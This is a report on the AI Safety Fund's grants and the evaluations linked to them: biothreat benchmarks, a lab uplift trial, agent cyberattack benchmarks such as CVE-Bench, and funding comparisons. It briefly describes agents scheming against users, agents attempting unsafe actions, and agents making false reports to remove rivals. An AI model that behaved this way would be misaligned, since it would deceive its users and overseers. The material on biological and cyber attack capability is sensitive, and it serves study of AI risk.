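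SecureBio set out to learn whether models could match virologists, and did not expect to find that models had begun to surpass virologists a year earlier, roughly when the fund started inviting its first grantees. The test was late in that some models could already pass it before it was finished, but without it, the companies and the public would have had much weaker evidence of how good the models were.

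### What a high score means

A high score shows that a model can give good written advice on a well-described laboratory problem. Such advice is useful to a scientist developing a vaccine and could also be useful to a trained scientist with bad intentions.

The test is less informative about beginners, partly because experts wrote the questions in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that novices may not know what to ask, whether an answer is wrong or how to follow it up. If one suggestion in five is bad, a virologist will probably notice it, but a beginner may spend a week on it. The test also cannot measure manual skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination.

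A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model cannot answer questions about failed experiments, it probably won't be much help with them, so its developer has some reason to consider it safe in this respect. If it outscores the experts, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out danger and needs other evidence, such as an uplift study.

### How companies use the test

The Frontier Model Forum says SecureBio's questions are available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. At least one company outside the Forum's founding group has used them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes the text-only part of the test in its assessment of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The report gives an expert score of 21.1% on that part and cautions that the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out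 misuse from start to finish.

Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but the model is open-weight, so users could retrain it to refuse far fewer. The company also says the full test has 279 questions rather than 322. Developers may therefore be using different versions, so small differences between their published scores may mean little.

The larger companies publish biology results too. Hong and colleagues cite reports on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon when they discuss strong scores on knowledge tests of this kind. They also used the Virology Capabilities Test as one of three benchmarks to choose which models to offer the novices in their trial.

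A benchmark score makes a model safer only if the company acts on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. One policy named two other biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, but did not give a score on either that would trigger extra safeguards. The reviewers scored the policy 10% on defining its thresholds in numbers. A company with such a policy is free to decide that a worrying result, even on an excellent benchmark, does not require extra safeguards.

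### From an attack plan to a thousand prompts

Nemesys Insights and a second company, Frontier Design Group, developed the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark to test whether a model could help at any stage of a biological attack, including non-biological stages that involve planning or secrecy. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue that a long list of unrelated questions can hide a serious danger. A model might answer only 25% of the questions on such a list, but if those answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one task, the low score would understate the danger.

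To avoid this, the researchers started with the attack and worked down to the questions. Ten biosecurity experts helped them divide a bacterial attack into nine broad categories, from the decision to seek a biological weapon to avoiding detection, and divided these into 27 elements. The experts then listed the tasks within each element. They left out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism and concentrated on those they expected to stay the same for at least five years.

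Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical training in biology wrote questions an attacker might need answered for each task. The study included non-experts because a small group of amateurs would ask different questions than people in a government weapons program. At least three people worked on each task, and five worked on those where the experts thought AI could help most. The researchers then removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that were easy to answer without AI.

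*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into prompts, the exact text that a tester gives to a model. The team collected candidate prompts from online contributors, red-teaming exercises and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts, and kept only those that could reveal uplift, meaning that a person could not easily find the answer with ordinary search tools.

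| Stage of the work | Number |
|---|---|
| Categories | 9 |
| Elements | 27 |
| Tasks | 117 |
| Questions that an attacker might ask | 2,991, cut to 1,361 |
| Candidate prompts | More than 7,000 |
| Final prompts | 1,010 |

The main weakness of this method is that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody involved had ever planned a biological attack. They had to infer what an attacker would ask from past cases and their own reasoning, and a real attacker may think of something else. The benchmark also covers only bacteria, not viruses, and doesn't test models connected to automated laboratories.

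### What the bacterial benchmark found

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), the third paper in the series, reports a test of the benchmark on one unnamed open model. The model refused only about 8% of the prompts, but the team had tried to keep refusals low. Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, originality, how readily a user would accept them, and how dangerous they would be if made public.

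The team set a cautious threshold of 6 out of 10 and a more tolerant one of 8. A higher score always means more cause for concern, so an accurate answer counts against the model.

| Measure | Average out of 10 | Answers scoring 6 or more | Answers scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger if public | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
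| All three together | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model's answers were usually correct but often too incomplete to act on. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold and A- at the tolerant one.

These grades are reassuring only if the grading scale is sensible, and the researchers chose the scale themselves. Ten percent of the answers crossed the cautious threshold for all three of accuracy, completeness and danger, and the model still received an A for this result. The team had also warned that a low total could conceal full instructions for a single task. But it published results only for the whole benchmark, for the nine categories and by the reason for including each prompt, so readers can't tell whether the worst answers came from one task or many.

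Some of the published numbers don't agree either. The team counts 124 answers above the cautious threshold on its combined risk score, which is 13% of 942, but its results table gives 10.1%. A looser measure counts answers that are either dangerous or both accurate and complete. The team reports that 47.6% of all answers met this standard, but also that between 76% and 94% did in each of the nine categories, which is impossible because an overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The overall figure is more plausible, because at most about 60% of the answers could have qualified, given the table above. The grades use that figure, so they may be right, but the breakdown by category is unreliable.

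The pilot also had no participants trying to complete a task. The researchers inferred uplift because ordinary searches had not easily answered the prompts and because of the experts' opinion of the answers. This is a reasonable way to find topics that deserve attention, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

### Why the bacterial benchmark was slow to appear

According to a June 2025 announcement by the Frontier Model Forum, an information hazard review was delaying both Nemesys's benchmark and the papers about it. The papers came out in December. The first and third do not name a funder, so readers would have to find the Forum's announcement to learn that the fund had supported the work.

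Ackerman and colleagues limited the benchmark's ordered list of tasks to vetted users because an attacker could have used it as a plan. After the review, they also removed the details of four of the nine categories from the public version. People with an established record in AI safety can request the full scheme.

The benchmark comes without correct answers, which makes it less dangerous to share and keeps the answers out of models' training data. But it is expensive to use because a panel of experts has to read and rate the answers each time someone tests a model, whereas a company can run a multiple-choice test automatically.

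### The laboratory trial

Neither benchmark could show whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

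The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they did not need.

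The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. This made the trial a better test of what the models could do, but they may also have given more help than an ordinary customer would get.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). It met the threshold when the researchers counted only the 128 people who had attended regularly, but that comparison is less reliable because the two groups may have lost different kinds of people.

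The AI group also got further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. AI may therefore have helped people start and make progress without helping many more of them finish.

### Why AI did not help more

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models, but the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

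Some participants also made little use of the models' capabilities. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the work included judging the health of cells by eye. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so lack of use can't be the whole explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

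Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the trial leaves a modest effect open

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. The researchers had planned it assuming that many more people would finish, and the specialists and experienced forecasters who were surveyed were also too optimistic.

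| Completion of the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group succeeded, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

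The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with the internet alone. If 10% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14% would complete it with AI. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is sound, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the interval extends from a moderate decrease in success to a large increase. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

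This estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. It makes a modest benefit more likely than not, but doesn't establish one. The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect. If the models could have made most beginners competent virologists within eight weeks, far more than four of the 77 would have completed the sequence.

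Even that conclusion applies only to models from mid-2025. The participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the companies had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst case, since the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

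In some ways, a real attacker would also find the work harder than the participants did. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the DNA work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The trial therefore tested laboratory skills, which are only part of what someone would need to make a dangerous virus.

### Who paid for the trial and who approved its publication

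The trial probably did not use the AI Safety Fund's money. Hong and colleagues credit grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, but do not mention the fund. Packard had contributed to the fund, but the researchers list Packard separately, which suggests that it gave money directly to the trial. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum credited the fund with supporting the two benchmarks, but said that the Forum itself was financing the trial with Sentinel Bio.

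This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Forum could have paid its share from the fund without saying so. It was taking over the fund at about that time, and its announcement gave the fund's email address for questions. But if the money was separate, the Forum's support for outside biology research goes beyond the grants the fund has announced.

The Forum also had a role in deciding whether to publish the results. It had promised that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. The board that authorized publication included one representative of the Forum and one of Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues thank ten board members by name, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, but do not explain how the board made decisions or whether one member could have blocked publication.

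The Forum's seat on the review board created a conflict of interest, because its members sell the models that the participants were using. A review for dangerous information does make sense for a study of this kind, and a funder may have useful expertise. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with the study's design or operations. The researchers report that they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

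The trial had several protections against a biased result. The researchers registered their plan before it began, an independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for producing a virus because the materials they supplied had made the original standard unrealistic. They made the change before they knew the results for each group, so they could not have chosen it to favor one group.

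### The biology projects in the second round

The second round moved partly from measuring models' knowledge toward testing what they can do and building defenses. The Frontier Model Forum announced the four biology projects by title only. The California Institute of Technology's BioSentinel project uses AI to detect "protein mimetic biothreats", which probably means proteins that imitate dangerous ones. Its title is the only one of the four that describes a defense against a biological threat rather than a test of AI.

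Faculty AI is working on automated red teaming for biological risks, in which a program does much of the human tester's work. This could make retesting each new model much cheaper, although someone still has to check whether an apparently dangerous answer is correct. FutureHouse's project concerns benchmarks for AI that designs experiments, an ability that would be as useful to legitimate scientists as to an attacker.

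SecureBio's grant is for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. SecureBio has since introduced *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that closely fits this description, although the match doesn't prove that the fund paid for it. The agents it tests can use tools and search the web, and its tasks are chosen to represent steps along a path to serious harm. These linked steps resemble Nemesys's approach, but the design also calls for tests that are quick to run and carefully defined human baselines, so that researchers can compare an agent with people doing the same work.

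According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models could already do some of the design work and write code to operate a laboratory robot. The trial did not test this kind of help because its participants had to do the physical work themselves. An agent that can control a robot might avoid some of the manual difficulties that stopped them, but only for a user who has the robot, the materials and enough knowledge to notice when something has gone wrong.

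## The cybersecurity and AI agent projects

Seven of the 11 second-round grants paid for work outside biology. At the round's average of about $473,000 per grant, they would total about $3.3 million. As of December 2026, no publication crediting the fund was known from any of the seven projects. Only one recipient, the Institute for Decentralized AI, is known to have publicly acknowledged its grant, in an advertisement for visiting researchers.

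This doesn't mean the projects failed. They could last a year, so any that began when the Frontier Model Forum named the grantees in December 2025 would only just be ending. Some results may also have been published without mentioning the fund, since two of the three papers on the bacterial benchmark named no funder. For most of the seven projects, the only public description is a title in the Forum's announcement. Other studies of the same questions give a better idea of what the grantees might find.

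Even less is known about the first round. Its two identified projects were biological, but some of the other ten grantees may have worked on cybersecurity or agents.

### Agents that operate a computer

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, typically by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Someone could use such an agent to attack other people's computers, or the agent could harm its own user, for example by entering a password on a fraudulent website. The Forum did not say which of these risks the project covers or how the researchers will measure them.

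AI agents already posed a serious danger to users in 2025. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark from outside the fund, tested ten agents on risky computer tasks. Most of them attempted something unsafe more than 75% of the time and completed it more than 45% of the time. The gap is not very reassuring, because an agent that fails to do harm only because it lacks skill may succeed after its developer improves it.

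An Illinois group had already published a detailed method for testing AI agents on attacks against other computers in *CVE-Bench* (2025). The fund does not appear to have paid for this benchmark. The paper's acknowledgments credit Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences with financial support and the US government's AI Safety Institute with other help. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the fund, but the researchers thank it directly. It is not clear whether the same group holds the Illinois grant.

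### How CVE-Bench scores an attack

The researchers chose 40 known flaws in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. For each flaw, they built a working copy of the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and carried out the attack themselves to prove it was possible. This took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw, or 200 to 960 hours for the whole benchmark.

An agent then had up to 30 rounds of action to achieve any one of eight goals, such as crashing the site, changing its database or logging in as an administrator. A program checked whether it had succeeded. For example, the program detected changes to the database by calculating a table's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes when the table's contents do. Success therefore meant that the agent had done something harmful to a working system, so experts didn't have to judge whether its plan sounded dangerous,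 as they did for the bacterial benchmark.

Each agent tried to exploit the flaws under two conditions. In the "one-day" condition, it received the published description of the flaw, as an attacker would after a public warning. In the "zero-day" condition, it had to find a way in without the description. The application and the goals stayed the same, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the description helped.

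The best results were 13% without the description and 25% with it, or about five and ten of the 40 flaws. This suggests that a public warning helps attackers before every site has installed the repair. However, when given five attempts, one of the three agents found more flaws without the description than with it. The researchers saw in its logs that it had sometimes found an easier way in than the one described.

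In one test, the agent received a description of a flaw in a payroll system but broke in through a different flaw, in the login form. The benchmark counted this as a success, which is reasonable for judging whether the site is safe from the agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent could use the flaw in the description. The scoring rule can also miss real attacks, because any damage outside the eight goals scores zero.

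All three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o, but their scores differed because they had different tools and ways of organizing their work. One did especially well at breaking into databases because it had a standard tool for testing them. CVE-Bench therefore measures a model together with the software around it. A company that tested a model with poor tools could honestly report a low score and still underestimate what an attacker could do with better ones.

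### People with and without AI

Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The project's title does not specify whether participants will attack or defend systems. Studying defense would be a useful addition, since the fund's cybersecurity call was mainly about attacks. If AI helped attackers and defenders equally, a study of attackers alone would exaggerate the danger.

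The nearest published comparison is a study by the research organization RAND, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), not the fund. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI. The participants worked through three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack, between September 2025 and January 2026.

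AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so there was little evidence from those chains about whether AI helps. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. The increase among novices is roughly one extra success for every six people, which would be important if a larger trial confirmed it.

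Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so the finishers in the two groups may not have been equally skilled.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. This trial left the safety filters on, unlike the biology trial, so its results may understate what the models could do for someone who had bypassed their safeguards.

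### Industrial control systems

Nemesys Insights, which helped build the bacterial benchmark, is combining a benchmark with an uplift study for industrial control systems. These are the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations, waterworks and factories. An attack on one can damage equipment or cut off a public service.

Most cybersecurity benchmarks cover ordinary computing, such as websites and Linux servers. Control systems often use specialized protocols and may give an attacker less information when a command fails. An agent that is good at breaking into websites will not necessarily be good at attacking a waterworks, so control systems need their own benchmark.

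The British government has already built simulated cyberattacks for testing AI agents. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step attack on a control system and a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used during the test, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress, and it found no point at which the improvement stopped.

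This is a problem for any grantee with a limited budget. A team that can afford only short runs may report that a model fails at step three, when an attacker with more money could have run it for longer and got further. The Nemesys uplift study could still add something new, because the British test covered only models working alone.

### Agents that punish one another

The University of Toronto is studying whether sanctioning can regulate groups of AI agents built on language models. In sanctioning, agents penalize others for breaking a rule. Sanctioning could matter when agents with different owners trade or share resources, because no single company can control all of them.

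The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, shows why a penalty might help. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (refuse to cooperate). The table gives one agent's payoffs in the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last column adds a hypothetical fine of 2 points for defecting.

| Other agent's choice | Cooperate | Defect | Defect and pay the fine |
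|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 | -1 |

Without the fine, an agent gets 1 more point by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Two selfish agents therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each get 2 by cooperating. Any fine above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice in both cases.

If agents lose something by imposing a fine, each is better off leaving the job to others, and the threat of a fine disappears. Removing offenders has a different weakness, because agents can make false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the simplest rule removes every agent that a competitor reports, so an agent could eliminate an honest rival by lying. The paper also explores more robust rules.

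*CoopEval*, from researchers at Toronto, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, is related work, though not a confirmed product of the grant. It tested six models in four games. The models consistently defected when they played once with nothing to encourage cooperation. Binding contracts and a trusted mediator were the most effective ways to encourage it. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped, but the effect fell sharply when partners changed.

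If this holds outside simple games, informal punishment may be a weak safeguard among agents that rarely meet twice. In real transactions, agents may also disagree about whether anyone broke a rule, whereas in these games every choice and payoff is clear.

A shared topic is weak evidence that the AI Safety Fund supported a paper. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), also on this subject, studies language models that free-ride on others' contributions and thanks Gillian Hadfield and her lab for advice on sanctioning among AI agents. It lists eight funders, including Schmidt Sciences, but not the AI Safety Fund.

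### Oversight and monitoring

The Institute for Decentralized AI is developing ways to oversee networks of agents that have no central controller. A fraudulent agent might, for example, send one slightly odd request to each of a hundred other agents. Each agent's owner would see a single harmless-looking message, and the owners could detect the pattern only by sharing warnings. They may not want to share their data with competitors, so the technical problem is to detect the pattern without giving all their data to one overseer.

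The institute is part of the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy. The Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)* (2025) announced that Samuele Marro, a Cosmos fellow, had launched the institute. The institute offered five funded visiting positions, four at Oxford and one at Stanford, for work on subjects such as agent security and detecting unusual behavior across a network. Its *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford* credits a grant from the AI Safety Fund.

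The deadline for the visiting positions was 8 October, so the institute had its award at least two months before the Forum announced the grantees. Other grantees may also have started early. In this case, the fund's money helped establish a new organization and bring in researchers. That may be more valuable in the long run than one paper, but there are no known research results attributable to the grant.

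Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming, an agent's covert pursuit of goals that its users did not give it. The monitors do this without examining the model's inner workings. FAR.AI is measuring what it calls the "safety-adversary gap" in language models, which probably means the difference between how safely they behave in ordinary use and under deliberate attack.

### What a one-year grant can deliver

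A $500,000 grant is enough to build a substantial benchmark. At an assumed $100 an hour, reproducing the 40 attacks in CVE-Bench would have cost between $20,000 and $96,000, which would leave most of such a grant for design, analysis and further tests.

The results can go out of date within a year. In February 2026, 11 months after CVE-Bench appeared, OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the original version, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). This score is not exactly comparable with the earlier 13% and 25%, because the agents' tools and test conditions may have differed and auditors later found problems with the original scoring. But even if errors explain much of the increase, the first results were no longer a useful guide to what the best models could do.

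Trials with people have the same problem. The newest models in the RAND trial dated from August 2025, more than nine months before the results came out in May 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex had appeared in the meantime.

The tests can remain useful after their first results are out of date. Running CVE-Bench costs less than $100, so a team can repeat it for each important new model. Repeated testing also shows how fast models are improving, which is more useful than a single score when the next model is only months away. UK AISI's comparison covered models released over 18 months, longer than the fund allows a project to last. A grantee could get a similar trend within a year by testing older models, if the companies still offered them.

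Measurements of human performance can also remain useful after companies release new AI models, because the time people needed for a task doesn't change. The researcher Sean Peters used two small grants arranged through Manifund, a website for charitable funding, to move into AI safety. His work included a study of how long cybersecurity tasks take people, based on 10 professionals. He used the results to estimate the length of task that AI models can handle. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the study shows that useful work in this field doesn't always require half a million dollars.

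Even a good benchmark needs maintenance. The second version of CVE-Bench corrected scoring problems, and a later update replaced one of the eight goals with a stricter one. A researcher whose grant ended with the first publication might have no money for such corrections. The fund's remaining money could pay for repairs and repeat tests, which would fit the Forum's plan for narrowly scoped projects, but the Forum has not said whether it will fund such work.

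## How the fund compares in size with company budgets and other safety funders

The AI Safety Fund is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies that set it up. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends $10 million on research and development about every 72 minutes. The fund is also far smaller than the leading philanthropic program in AI safety, but about the same size as a grant program the British government launched in 2024.

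### Which comparisons are fair

The fund is a one-time pool of $10 million, while company accounts cover a quarter or a year. Spread over October 2023 to December 2026, it averages about $3.2 million a year, which is the right figure to compare with a yearly budget. The full $10 million is better compared with other one-time sums, such as a single large grant.

Research and development (R&D) expense is the closest match in a company's accounts, since it includes the pay of the people who build AI models. But the match is loose, because Alphabet's R&D also covers products such as its search engine, YouTube and phones.

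Capital spending buys data centers and other lasting equipment, so it mainly shows what a company can afford. A company's researchers can run safety experiments in the same data centers that serve its customers, so high capital spending isn't evidence that the company neglects safety.

Revenue is another measure of ability to pay. The press often reports OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue as a run rate, which is the revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. Run rates are unaudited, and a fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past 12 months.

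The companies were also smaller when they announced the fund. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A payment that looks trivial against its 2026 revenue would have been a larger share of its revenue in 2023. However, the companies could have added to the fund as they grew, and there is no sign that they did.

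### How quickly the companies spend or earn $10 million

Alphabet (2026) reported unaudited R&D expense of $18.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. Microsoft spent about $16.7 billion on R&D in the six months to December 2025.

Alphabet expected to spend even more on capital projects, between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). At the midpoint of $200 billion, $10 million is 0.005% of the year's total. Alphabet would spend that amount in about 26 minutes, and the fund's yearly average of $3.2 million in about eight.

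EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes Anthropic's figure from the company's own filing. OpenAI's run rate is much less certain. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts it near $50 billion, but Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, citing unnamed sources. The table uses the lower figure.

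| Company and measure | Amount | Time to reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, planned capital spending, 2026 | About $200 billion | 26 minutes |
| Anthropic, revenue run rate, October 2026 (unaudited) | About $81 billion a year | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Alphabet, R&D, second quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | $18.2 billion | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| OpenAI, revenue run rate, October 2026 (unaudited) | About $50 billion a year | 1 hour 45 minutes |
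| Microsoft, R&D, second half of 2025 | $16.7 billion | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 4 hours 51 minutes |

These times flatter the companies in one respect. The $10 million came from eight contributors, so each company gave only part of it.

The companies could have afforded to give more. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $133.7 billion for the year to June 2026. In the last quarter of that year alone, its stake in Anthropic, another corporate contributor to the fund, produced a paper gain of $3.2 billion, or 320 times the value of the fund.

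Alphabet has less spare cash than its profits suggest, because it is spending so much on AI. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion. But the company held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, and paying for a second AI Safety Fund would not have visibly changed either figure.

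### What the companies disclose about safety spending

The most useful ratio would compare what a company pays outside safety researchers with what it spends on its own safety research. Suppose a company gave the fund $2 million over three years and spent $300 million on internal safety work in the same period. It would have given outsiders less than 1% of its safety money. If it had spent only $10 million internally, the same gift would look generous, at about 17% of the total.

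Nobody outside the companies can work out this ratio for the fund's founders. Alphabet reports all its R&D spending on a single line of its income statement, with no separate figure for safety. Starting with its 2027 annual report, Alphabet will have to break down some expenses by type, such as pay and depreciation, under a new US accounting rule, but not by the purpose of the research.

Anthropic disclosed much more about its finances in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), lists ten main findings, and a safety budget isn't among them. The filing is long and may still include one, but it couldn't be compared with Anthropic's contribution to the fund, which isn't public. Google's and Microsoft's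 contributions aren't public either. OpenAI's non-profit is on record as contributing $1 million, but there is no known OpenAI safety budget to compare that with.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticizes the labs, also complains that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the filing. He is judging how the company presents itself to investors, who may not like to hear that it would give up revenue, not how much it spends.

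Even if companies published their safety budgets, the figures might not be comparable, because companies could define safety differently. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company might count the work as safety and another as product development. Safety budgets would also leave out some costs. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. The main cost of such a delay is revenue earned later or lost to a competitor.

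### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, the month it helped found the Forum, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In a promise that resembled a safety budget, it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years.

The words "to date" made the pledge smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 1,000 units three years later, it would still have owed the team only 20 units, or 2% of the new total.

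The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share. OpenAI had not said how much computing power the 20% represented, so outsiders could not check whether the team had received it. The AI Safety Fund is a much smaller commitment but easier to verify, because the Forum has published a total for each round and the names of the second-round grantees.

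### Philanthropic and public funders

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, a daily average larger than the whole AI Safety Fund.

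| Funder or program | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 | Outside research on the risks of frontier models |
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call | About $40 million planned | Five months in 2025 | Research on detecting and preventing AI misbehavior |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety total | $351 million committed | 2025 | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
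| Coefficient Giving, AI safety total | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | Same |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Approved in 2026 | A new organization for alignment research |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | 2025 | Mostly academic safety research |
| British government's systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Launched October 2024, in phases | Risks in the places where people use AI |

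The rows overlap, so adding them up would give too high a total. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure, for example, includes the grant to Resolution.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is the nearest equivalent to the fund's calls, and closed about ten weeks after the last of them. It offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million in 21 research areas, many of them concerned with AI systems that deceive people or pursue their own goals. At the planned rate of $8 million a month, Open Philanthropy would have spent a sum equal to the AI Safety Fund in less than six weeks.

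Open Philanthropy also aimed to move faster. It expected to reply to researchers' initial 300-word summaries within two weeks and to decide on full proposals in about two months. A year later, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That grant is nearly as large as the total the AI Safety Fund has had available since 2023.

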